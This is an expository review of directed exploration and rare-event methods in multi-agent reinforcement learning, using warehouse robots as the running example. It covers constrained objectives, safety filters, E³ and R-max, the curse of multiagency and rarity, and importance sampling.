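# Directed exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning for finding safe behaviours

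## Several learning agents, rare dangers, and two meanings of safety in exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It explores when it tries actions whose results it does not yet know well. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do. Typical applications are warehouse robots, drone swarms and automated vehicles.

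Trial and error works poorly for rare dangers. An agent may most need practice in the moments before a collision but seldom encounter them. With several agents, these moments can be even rarer, because some dangers arise only when particular agents make particular moves at the same time. Directed exploration is meant to correct this by using knowledge gathered so far, such as visit counts, uncertainty or estimated danger, to choose what to try next, whereas undirected exploration chooses at random. Work on using directed exploration to find safe behaviours comes from reinforcement learning theory, rare-event simulation, driving research, constrained multi-agent learning and the training of language models, rather than from a single research programme.

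### From one agent to several

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out as follows. At each step the environment is in a state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards:

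$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\,\bigr]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps after the agent starts from $s$ and follows $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value from the states where its episodes (single runs of the task) begin.

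*Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the Markov game, an extension to several agents. Each of $N$ agents picks its own action, and the combination $\mathbf{a} = (a^1,\dots,a^N)$ is the joint action. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action. In the partially observable version, each agent must choose its action using only a local observation. Rewards can be opposed, as in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the cooperative case as one where all agents receive the same reward at every step. Many problems lie between these two cases.

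Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, work in a warehouse where two corridors cross at a junction wide enough for one robot. On each step, a robot can advance, wait or back up. Each robot senses only its own corridor and the edge of the junction, so neither detects the other until both have reached the edge. They share a reward for every parcel delivered. A and B collide only if both are at the edge and both advance in the same step, which is one of nine joint actions in one uncommon state. Suppose a third robot, C, now follows A with a gap of one robot's length. If A backs up to let B through while C advances, A and C both enter the gap and collide. Whether backing up is safe for A therefore depends on what C does in the same step.

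The state with A and B both at the edge is a safety-relevant state, which is one where harm occurs or where the agents' next choices determine whether it occurs. If A advances there while B happens to wait, the robots have had a near miss, meaning they got through a safety-relevant state without harm.

Three robots with three moves each have 27 joint actions, and ten robots have 59,049. Hao and colleagues give this exponential growth as one reason a single learner that controls all agents scales poorly. Training each agent separately avoids the growth, but each agent then faces an environment that keeps changing as the others learn. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls the method in its title the most common compromise. During training, the learning algorithm can use information about the whole system, such as the full state and every agent's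 actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own local information.

### Cost, threshold and multiplier

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever one occurs, but it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the best policy allows collisions in exchange for faster delivery. If it is too large, the robots may stop doing their job. At the junction, for example, robots can avoid every collision by always waiting, but then they deliver nothing. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of robot teams passing through a narrow gate, notes that under a heavy safety penalty the robots may wander locally instead of advancing.

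Much of the literature therefore keeps safety out of the reward. A separate signal, the cost $c$, records unsafe events, and a constraint threshold $d$ sets the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, write the resulting problem for a cooperative team as

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

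If a collision at the junction costs 1 and ends the episode, everything else costs 0, and costs are not discounted, then $J_C$ is the probability of a collision per episode, and a threshold of 0.01 permits one collision in a hundred episodes. Published thresholds can be much looser. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with single simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25, with costs for events such as hitting an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit. "Safe" here means within budget, so a policy can be called safe while still causing some harm. A stricter formulation forbids any violation at any step. Kushwaha and colleagues say that learning is much harder under this formulation and that many algorithms rely on an external mechanism to enforce it.

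With several agents, researchers can set a separate cost and threshold for each agent or one set for the team. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, argue for the team approach because a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail. However, a team cost does not identify which agents caused the harm. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three warehouse robots carrying one large load towards an obstacle. One robot needs to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards, but if all three receive equal blame for a crash, their corrections conflict and the team deadlocks. Their method estimates how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation and divides the cost accordingly. In their transport task, it achieved 1.6 to 5.1 times the rate of safe successes of the constrained methods they compared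 it with.

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the constraint back into a penalty, but one whose size adjusts during training. The penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and the combined objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, maximising this expression amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. Kushwaha and colleagues accordingly interpret the multiplier as a price on violating the constraint. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

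$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Take $\eta = 10$ and the junction threshold of 0.01. While the robots collide in 5% of episodes, each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.4, so collisions become steadily more expensive. Once the rate has dropped to 0.5%, each update lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05. If the policy stays below the threshold for long enough the multiplier reaches zero, and training then follows the reward alone until the cost exceeds the threshold again.

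This mechanism is less reliable when dangers are rare, because the algorithm has to estimate $J_C$ from a batch of episodes. If the robots' true collision rate is 2%, twice what the threshold permits, a batch of 100 episodes will still contain no collision about 13% of the time, and the multiplier will fall when it should rise. A larger batch reduces that error, but it does not help if A and B hardly ever reach the edge together in training. The measured cost then stays under the threshold whatever the robots would do there, and they receive hardly any penalty that would teach them to give way. The constraint holds only on average over the situations that occurred in training, so the same policy could violate it in a busier warehouse.

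### Exploration for safety and safe exploration

One response is to have the robots meet at the edge many times while they are still learning. This is exploration for safety, in which agents seek out danger during training so that the final policy can avoid it or get out of it. It is easily confused with safe exploration, which means learning while keeping harm during training itself low or absent.

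Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the requirement of safe exploration precisely. If the agent uses policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ in successive episodes, then

$$J_C(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for all } n \in \{1,\dots,N\}.$$

Their formulation allows poor performance during training, but not exceeding the cost limit. Exploration for safety, by contrast, concerns only the final policy. How much the difference matters depends on where training takes place, since a collision in a simulator wastes some computing time but one on a warehouse floor can break a robot. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints in both training and deployment, but a headline score may cover only one. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues test whether the final policy is safe, after 500 million training steps, and report violations during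 training separately.

An experiment with a two-player version of the video game Snake shows how a method can achieve either aim without the other. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield, a program that calculates the risk of each available move over the next several steps and blocks those that are too risky. The experimenters trained snakes with and without the shield, using a reward that encouraged them to cut off the opponent, and then had each play 1,000 games. With a strict shield running, the snake never lost a game to a collision. When the shield was removed, the snake trained with it won 698 games and committed more safety violations than the snake trained without it, which won 870. The unprotected snake had crashed during training and learned from it. Penalising the shielded learner for every blocked move raised its unshielded wins to 776 at best.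 With the shield back in place, the difference nearly vanished, at 906 wins against 913.

The gap can be far wider in a team of robots. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles, using a filter that corrected any unsafe joint action before the robots carried it out. When the filter was removed, robots trained this way with a standard learning algorithm reached every goal but collided in 98.3% of episodes.

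They attribute this to two effects of the filter. It turned many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the algorithm credited the unsafe proposals with the good results that followed. It also kept near-collision states out of the training data, so the robots got no practice in them. Switching to an algorithm that learns only from the actions carried out corrected much of the misplaced credit and cut collisions to 8.0% of episodes. The lack of practice remained a problem, and robots trained this way collided in every episode when the researchers put 16 of them in the arena.

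Gadipudi and colleagues supplied the missing states artificially. They generated configurations in which robots were close to, and moving towards, one another or obstacles, computed what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to imitate it. No robot had to enter these states, even in simulation. Collisions fell to zero in the original setting and to 7.0% of episodes with 16 robots. This comes close to satisfying both aims, and for the junction it would mean training A and B on many meetings at the edge without any of them taking place. The method needs a filter that can already compute a safe response, which requires a model of how the robots move and access to every robot's state. Without such a filter, the agents have to find the safe response themselves, which generally means trying actions in dangerous situations.

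Another option is to never remove the protection. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation while restricting the agent as little as possible, an agent trained and deployed with that filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. How the policy would behave without the filter then makes no practical difference. Filtering a whole team's actions can be slow, however. The joint filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used took 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, a third of the time available for each control decision, not counting the time needed to collect every robot's state.

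## Why random trial and error misses rare dangers

Agents that train without a filter have to enter dangerous situations before they can learn what to do there, and how often they enter them depends on how they explore. Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, divided exploration methods into undirected and directed ones and compared how long each takes to learn.

### Two families of exploration

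The simplest undirected method is the random walk, in which the agent picks every action with equal probability. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random instead. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, favours better-looking actions by degrees:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

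Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. A high temperature $\tau$ makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes it nearly greedy. Both rules use estimates of reward, but neither takes into account what the agent has explored. If two actions have the same estimated value, the agent is equally likely to pick either, even if it has tried one ten thousand times and the other never.

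Directed methods keep a record of the agent's experience and use it to choose where to explore. An agent can prefer states it has rarely visited, actions it has not taken for a long time, or places where its predictions have been poor. Thrun and Moller (1991) built an early version with two neural networks, one that predicted the results of actions and a "competence map" that predicted the first network's error. At each step, they also trained the map on a few randomly generated situations, with the largest possible error as the target, so that its predicted error rose again in places the agent had stopped visiting. Another approach is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as a preference for actions whose value is uncertain.

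Thrun and Moller compared an agent that explores at random to a child who burns itself again and again. Amin and colleagues raise the same concern about real robots, which may repeatedly choose unsafe actions. Random exploration can do badly on both kinds of safety because it repeats accidents the agent has already learned about and seldom reaches those that take several steps to cause.

### How long a random search takes

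Whitehead (1991) analysed an agent that receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing anywhere else. All its estimates start at zero and stay there until it first reaches the goal, so every action looks equally good and the agent wanders at random. He assumed that actions are deterministic and that the agent can undo any action in one step. He also assumed that the number of actions leading towards the goal is the same in every state inside the outer boundary, and that the number leading away is too. The search then reduces to a random walk along a line, where the agent's position is its distance from the goal.

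Let $P_+$ be the probability that a move which changes the agent's distance to the goal increases it, and let $D$ be the distance from the goal to the farthest state. If $P_+$ is exactly one half, the expected search time grows linearly with $D$. If $P_+$ is larger, the time grows exponentially with $D$, with base $P_+/(1-P_+)$. Suppose the agent starts 10 steps from the goal and $D$ is 50. With $P_+ = 0.5$, the agent needs 910 steps on average. With $P_+ = 0.55$, it needs about 1.1 million, or about 25 billion if $D$ is 100.

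The target of such a search could be a dangerous state instead of a rewarding one. Whitehead thought $P_+$ would exceed one half in many interesting problems, such as assembling an engine by fitting parts together at random, where most actions are useless or undo earlier progress. Dangers that require matching moves from several agents are similar because most joint actions break the pattern, although these problems lack the regular layout in his analysis. His remedy was to bring in outside knowledge. If a critic tells the learner, even infrequently, whether its last action was right, the search time no longer grows exponentially.

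Thrun proved that, even without a critic, a directed method takes only polynomial time in the finite, deterministic domains where undirected search takes exponential time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. His proof covers counter-based exploration, in which the agent counts its visits to each state and favours actions that lead to states it has visited less often.

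Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replied that the learning algorithm did not need an added exploration method at all. A small change to the rewards or to the starting estimates was enough. In the version they describe in *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), every action costs 1 and all estimates start at zero. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent updates

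$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow -1 + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b),$$

and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. An action that the agent has tried now has a negative estimate, whereas an untried one still stands at zero and looks better. The estimates therefore double as a record of what the agent has explored, and it needs no random moves. Starting with high estimates and leaving the rewards alone can have the same effect, as Koenig and Simmons showed in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

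In an environment with $S$ states, this agent reaches a goal in at most on the order of $S^3$ steps. No method that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on that growth rate in the worst case, because on some layouts any such method may need $(S^3 - S)/6$ steps, or 1,330 for 20 states. An agent that also learns a map and plans with it needs only on the order of $S^2$ steps on some layouts.

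The proof assumes a single agent that observes the full state of an unchanging environment. It also assumes that the number of states is finite, that each action always has the same result in a given state, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. The warehouse junction violates several of these conditions when the robots learn separately, because each robot sees only part of the state and the other robot's behaviour keeps changing.

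Random exploration is often good enough in practice. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) lists ε-greedy and softmax among the most commonly used strategies and attributes their appeal partly to how little they assume about the task. In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) derived bounds based on the structure of the task to identify where random-walk exploration learns in polynomial time. Tang and Houthooft (2017) note that simple random methods suffice when the rewards are well shaped, meaning that they guide the agent gradually towards its goal. Rewards for delivering parcels may guide the robots well towards deliveries, but they do not guide them towards discovering a collision they have yet to experience.

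### E³ and R-max

Thrun's bounds and those of Koenig and Simmons apply where each action's result is certain. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) extended polynomial guarantees to environments where results depend on chance, using an algorithm called Explicit Explore or Exploit (E³). In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. The agent builds a model of the known states and represents all the others as a single extra state.

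When the agent reaches a known state, it uses its model to calculate two policies for the next $T$ steps. One collects as much reward as possible while staying among known states, and the other maximizes the chance of reaching an unfamiliar state. Let $G$ be the largest possible return over $T$ steps. Kearns and Singh proved that either some policy within the known states comes within $\alpha$ of the best policy's return, or some policy reaches an unfamiliar state with probability at least $\alpha/G$. If the best policy earns over $\alpha$ more than any policy that stays within the known states, the extra reward must come from paths that leave them. No path can contribute more than $G$, so those paths must have a total probability of at least $\alpha/G$.

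The number of steps that E³ needs is polynomial in the number of states $S$, the planning time $T$, the largest reward, and the required accuracy and confidence. Kearns and Singh assume that the agent can observe the state, and they leave aside environments with too many states to list. The polynomial can still be very large, because the number of trials needed to make a state known grows with the fourth power of $S\,T\,G/\varepsilon$, where $G$ is the largest average return and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With $S = 100$, $T = 50$, $G = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that fourth power is about $6 \times 10^{18}$.

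R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces the two policies with one and also covers games against an opponent. Its model has an entry for every joint action in every state. At the start, every entry gives the largest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives the same reward forever. The agent follows the policy that is best in this model and replaces an entry's imagined results with observed ones after enough trials. It may therefore explore without explicitly deciding to, because the model assigns such high rewards to unfamiliar entries.

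Brafman and Tennenholtz proved their result for two-player games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, such as zero-sum games. The opponent can influence which states the agent reaches, but it cannot deny an R-max agent both information and reward. If the opponent lets the agent reach unfamiliar entries in its model, the agent learns. Otherwise the agent stays among familiar entries, where the model is accurate, and earns nearly what it expected. The agent must recognise every state, see the opponent's action and the payoffs after each step, and know the largest possible reward in advance. The learning time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in the time a good policy takes to approach its long-run average reward.

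Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that an opponent's choices can permanently prevent an agent from experiencing some joint actions. Suppose robot A learns beside a robot B that always waits at the junction. A never observes what happens when both advance, so its model still assigns that joint action the largest possible reward. The error does no harm until A meets a robot that advances. A can then correct the error after a collision if it is still learning, but not if its policy was fixed after training.

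### The junction with two robots and with ten

Suppose each robot at the junction has five moves, because it can now also sidestep left or right. Suppose too that a certain collision occurs only if the robots make one exact joint action on each of three successive steps. Two robots have 25 joint actions. If both choose uniformly at random, they produce the sequence with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{25}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{15{,}625}.$$

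With a third robot there are 125 joint actions, and the probability falls to 1 in 1,953,125. In a million attempts, two robots would have 64 such collisions on average, while three robots would have about a 60% chance of having none. These figures also assume that every attempt starts in the right state, which robots acting at random would first have to reach.

Once the robots have started learning, the odds of a collision depend on what they have learned. If two ε-greedy robots have ε set to 0.1, each has a 2% chance of making any particular move other than its preferred one. If the collision requires such a move from both robots on all three steps, it happens once in about 15.6 billion attempts. If it requires only their preferred moves, it happens in 61% of attempts. The method readily exposes faults in what the robots usually do, but it seldom finds dangers that require several unusual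 moves.

A learner that controls all the robots and plans towards untried joint actions, as R-max does, would find the collision much sooner. Suppose each joint action always has the same result and any wrong one ends the attempt. With two robots, the learner needs at most 25 attempts to test every joint action at the first step. One of them leads to a new state, and the learner can repeat it while testing the joint actions there, then do the same for the third step. It therefore finds the collision within 75 attempts for two robots and within 375 for three. A learner that only counted its actions, and spread its attempts evenly over the 25 joint actions at the first step, would not achieve this because it would reach the second step only once in 25 attempts.

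Directed exploration needs far fewer attempts than random search, but the number still grows quickly with the number of robots. Ten robots have 9,765,625 joint actions, so the same procedure could take 29 million attempts. The number of joint states grows too. If each robot can be in any of 20 positions and has five moves, R-max needs 10,000 entries for two robots, a million for three and $10^{20}$ for ten. Its learning time is polynomial in the number of joint states and joint actions, but both numbers grow exponentially with the number of agents. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that an agent can treat several opponents as a single adversary, but that adversary then has a separate action for every combination of the opponents' actions.

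Theorists call this growth the curse of multiagency. One way to avoid part of it is to stop estimating a value for every joint action. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) traces this approach to V-learning, an algorithm in which the agents learn in a decentralised way. V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, that no agent could improve on for itself by deciding in advance to ignore it. The number of samples this takes can depend on the largest number of actions available to any one agent, instead of on the product of all the agents' numbers of actions. The agents do not necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best reply to the others' independent choices. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts proofs that learning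 a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples when the agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed.

Such bounds usually still depend on the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of robots when the state lists every robot's position. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) removes this dependence too, but only for games in which a linear function of given features can represent each agent's values. In May 2026, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* gave the first such result for games that have very many states and require agents to allow for errors in their model of the environment. These algorithms are efficient because they do not need to try every joint action, but this also means they can reach an equilibrium before the agents have tried the one joint action that causes a collision.

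### The curse of rarity

Reaching a dangerous state once is not enough for a neural network, which learns by averaging over many examples. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events make this kind of learning unreliable from the start. A network improves by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its parameters most improves its objective. Training estimates the gradient by averaging the contributions $Y_i$ of $n$ sampled situations. Liu and Feng divide the situations into safety-critical events, which have a small probability $p$, and normal ones. They then compare the usual estimate with one that keeps only the safety-critical contributions:

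$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\, I_i,$$

where $I_i$ is 1 for a safety-critical event and 0 otherwise.

The argument rests on two conditions. One is that normal situations contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so that both estimates aim at the same quantity. The other is that contributions are about as large in normal situations as in safety-critical ones. More exactly, the safety-critical share of the average squared contribution equals $p$. It follows that

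$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) \le p\,\operatorname{Var}(\tilde{\mu}).$$

If one situation in a million is safety-critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance of the filtered one. The contributions of normal situations cancel out on average, but in any one batch they add noise that obscures the few informative examples. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which they define as $-\log_{10} p$. In terms of the probability $p$ itself, the ratio of the variances grows as $1/p$.

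How well the conditions hold depends on the task. Liu and Feng illustrate the first with a network that learns to make surrounding traffic behave dangerously in order to test an automated vehicle. Uneventful driving contains little information for that purpose. However, a vehicle can learn to drive from uneventful driving, and the robots can learn to deliver parcels from uneventful trips. For these learners, the first condition is more plausible for the part of the gradient that comes from safety costs than for the whole gradient. The second condition is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. If collisions later produce much larger contributions than ordinary steps do, the ratio will be smaller than $1/p$. Liu and Feng say that rarity can cause trouble even if neither condition holds exactly.

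Filtering out normal situations leaves the number of dangerous ones unchanged. A batch of 1,000 situations will almost never contain a one-in-a-million event, and without one the filtered estimate is zero. Even if every safety-critical event contributed equally, an estimate accurate to within about 10% would take around 100 such events, or 100 million sampled situations. The learner therefore also needs to sample these events more often, for example through importance sampling, which reweights the samples to correct for the change in frequency.

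Liu and Feng add that safety improvements make the problem worse, since a safer policy produces fewer safety-critical events to learn from. If the robots collide in 5% of episodes, 10,000 episodes contain about 500 collisions, but at a rate of 0.1% they contain about ten. This argument is strong where collisions are the only useful data. Robots that become safer by staying away from the junction do lose practice there, but if they keep meeting at the edge and learn to give way, near misses and successful escapes remain common even as collisions become rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly argues that crash-prediction models for roads should learn from near misses and simulations, because learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient.

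Sequences of errors are rarer still. A vehicle may be unharmed if it misidentifies an object in one camera frame, but can crash if it does so in many successive frames. Liu and Feng say that safety-critical perception data often have more than a million normal cases for each critical one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle fewer than a thousand. They propose training on more rare-event data, improving networks' ability to generalise and reason, and preventing dangerous events with formal methods or extra sensors. In September 2026, *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* also presented rarity as a major obstacle to full autonomy, and constructed dangerous scenarios by working backwards from a collision.

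### Unfamiliar states and dangerous states

Directed exploration methods such as Thrun's, E³ and R-max do not by themselves supply the missing practice, because they lead agents towards unfamiliar states, most of which are harmless. In the two-robot warehouse, the state with both robots at the edge accounts for 25 of the 10,000 combinations of state and joint action, so a learner that covered them all evenly would have 0.25% of its trials there. With three robots, a single such state would receive about 0.01%. Once the learner had estimated the results of its actions there well enough, exploration would no longer lead it back, even if a neural network needed many more examples to learn a reliable escape.

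Optimistic agents may also never enter a dangerous region. E³ stops exploring when the known states already offer a return close enough to the best possible. Koenig and Simmons's bound covers only the time until the agent first reaches a goal, which can happen while much of the environment is still unexplored. Either result could hold for two robots that quickly found a good delivery schedule without ever meeting at the edge.

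An algorithm can meet the guarantees without learning about some rare dangers. In their proof, Kearns and Singh ignore paths that include a sufficiently improbable transition, because rewards are bounded and such paths can change the average return only slightly. Suppose the robots earn 1 unit per episode, lose all of it if they collide, and collide once in 1,000 episodes. Collisions then reduce their average return by 0.001. If the guarantee allows an error of 0.01, the robots can meet it without learning to avoid collisions. A separate constraint that strictly limits collisions would make them matter, but the robots would still have to experience collisions often enough to measure them.

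To explore towards danger, a learner needs information that distinguishes the junction from an empty corridor. Recorded costs provide some, but they stay at zero until the first collision. Near misses can provide it earlier. They add no recorded cost, but the presence of both robots at the edge is enough to mark the state as worth practising.

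## Making rare events frequent and correcting the estimates

A simulator can make a dangerous event happen far more often than it naturally would. This gives the learner many examples, but averages over them overstate the real danger. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting events drawn from the altered distribution so that their weighted averages estimate the averages under the true distribution.

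### How the weights work

Suppose the brakes of a warehouse robot fail on one trip in 1,000, whatever the robot does. A normal trip costs 1 and a trip with a brake failure costs 1,000, so the true average cost is 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.999. At the natural failure rate, a batch of 1,000 simulated trips has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimated average cost is 1, about half the true figure.

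Now let the simulator make the brakes fail on half of all trips. Each trip receives a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated probability:

$$w_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0.001}{0.5} = 0.002, \qquad w_{\text{normal}} = \frac{0.999}{0.5} = 1.998.$$

A failure enters the average as 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, and a normal trip as 1.998 × 1 = 1.998. Whatever the mix of the two in a batch, the weighted average lies between 1.998 and 2, so a handful of trips is enough. In general, if $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the altered one, which statisticians call the proposal distribution, then

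$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, if $q$ gives nonzero probability to every outcome that contributes to the true average.

The savings are large even when the aim is only to measure how often an event occurs. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of ordinary samples needed to estimate a probability $\mu$ with relative error $\epsilon$ as $(1-\mu)/(\mu\epsilon^2)$. For a probability of 0.001 and an error of 10%, that is 99,900 trips. If half of the trips end in failure and each failure has a weight of 0.002, 100 trips give the same precision. The ideal proposal would produce only the event, with each way it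 can happen occurring in its natural proportion. Constructing it requires the probability that the researcher wants to estimate, so practical methods can only approximate it.

Importance sampling could also steady the penalty multiplier used in constrained learning. If a batch contains no collisions, the multiplier can fall when it should rise. If a simulator raised the collision rate from its true value of 2% to 50%, each collision would have a weight of 0.04, and about 95% of batches of 100 episodes would give an estimate between 1.6% and 2.4%.

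Without the weights, the robot would prepare for the wrong conditions. Suppose that driving slowly prevents all harm from brake failures but adds 5 to the cost of every trip. In reality this saves about 1 per trip, so it is not worth doing. In the unweighted simulation it appears to save about 500, so the robot would learn to drive slowly everywhere. Designers who want that much caution can specify it openly by raising the cost of a failure or tightening the threshold. Methods that train adversary agents without reweighting leave this distortion uncorrected.

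### Rare events that happen whatever the agent does

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built these weights into a learning algorithm. In their model, each state $s$ has a small probability $\varepsilon(s)$ that an unusual event determines what happens next, regardless of the agent's action $a$:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon(s))\,f(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon(s)\,g(s' \mid s).$$

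Here $f$ gives the next state in normal operation and $g$ gives it after a rare event. The algorithm needs the true rate $\varepsilon(s)$, a simulator that can replace this with another rate $\hat\varepsilon(s)$, and a way to recognise the states that follow a rare event. It does not require knowledge of $f$ or $g$.

The starting point is temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state under a fixed policy. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Frank and colleagues' version repeats five operations:

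1. The agent picks an action using its fixed policy. The simulator triggers a rare event with probability $\hat\varepsilon(s)$, which starts at 0.5, and otherwise makes a normal transition.
2. The algorithm calculates the weight $w$. This is $\varepsilon(s)/\hat\varepsilon(s)$ after a rare event and $(1-\varepsilon(s))/(1-\hat\varepsilon(s))$ after a normal transition.
3. It updates the value of the state, with learning rate $\alpha$: $V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,w\,(r + \gamma V(s')) - V(s)\,]$.
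4. It updates a running estimate of how much each kind of transition contributes to the state's value. After a rare event, it moves $T(s)$ towards $\varepsilon(s)\,(r + \gamma V(s'))$. After a normal transition, it moves $U(s)$ towards $(1-\varepsilon(s))\,(r + \gamma V(s'))$.
5. It sets the new event rate to the rare events' share of the total, $\hat\varepsilon(s) = |T(s)|/(|T(s)|+|U(s)|)$, but never lets it come closer to 0 or 1 than a small margin $\delta$.

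The full algorithm also updates states visited shortly before, using a standard technique called eligibility traces.

In the example of the brakes, failures contribute 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to the average cost and normal trips contribute 0.999, so the rule gives a failure rate of almost exactly one half. If a failure had a cost of only 10, its contribution would be 0.01 and the rate would fall to about 1%. The simulator therefore generates events according to how much they contribute to the estimate. The margin $\delta$ keeps both kinds of transition occurring, even if early estimates are badly wrong. Frank and colleagues proved that the value estimates converge to the true values under mild conditions.

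The first test of the algorithm used randomly generated decision processes with ten normal states and one rare-event state. The event had a probability of 0.001 at each time step and brought an average reward of 10,000, compared with about 1 for a normal time step. The event brought a reward rather than a loss because one of the comparison methods required positive rewards. With these numbers, the rule in step 5 triggers the event on roughly a quarter of time steps.

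Each step of the ordinary learner represented 2,300 real steps, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. Even with that advantage, its estimates were less accurate than the new algorithm's, averaged over 70 runs. The new algorithm did almost as well as an older method that had access to every transition probability and could change any of them.

The second experiment simulated a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The fixed policy connected the cities in a tree of nine links and added capacity to any link that reached 90% of its limit. Any link failure splits the tree in two, and undelivered traffic brings heavy penalties. Each link failed about once in four years. Frank and colleagues put the daily probability of at least one failure at about 0.009, although nine independent links failing at that rate would give about 0.006.

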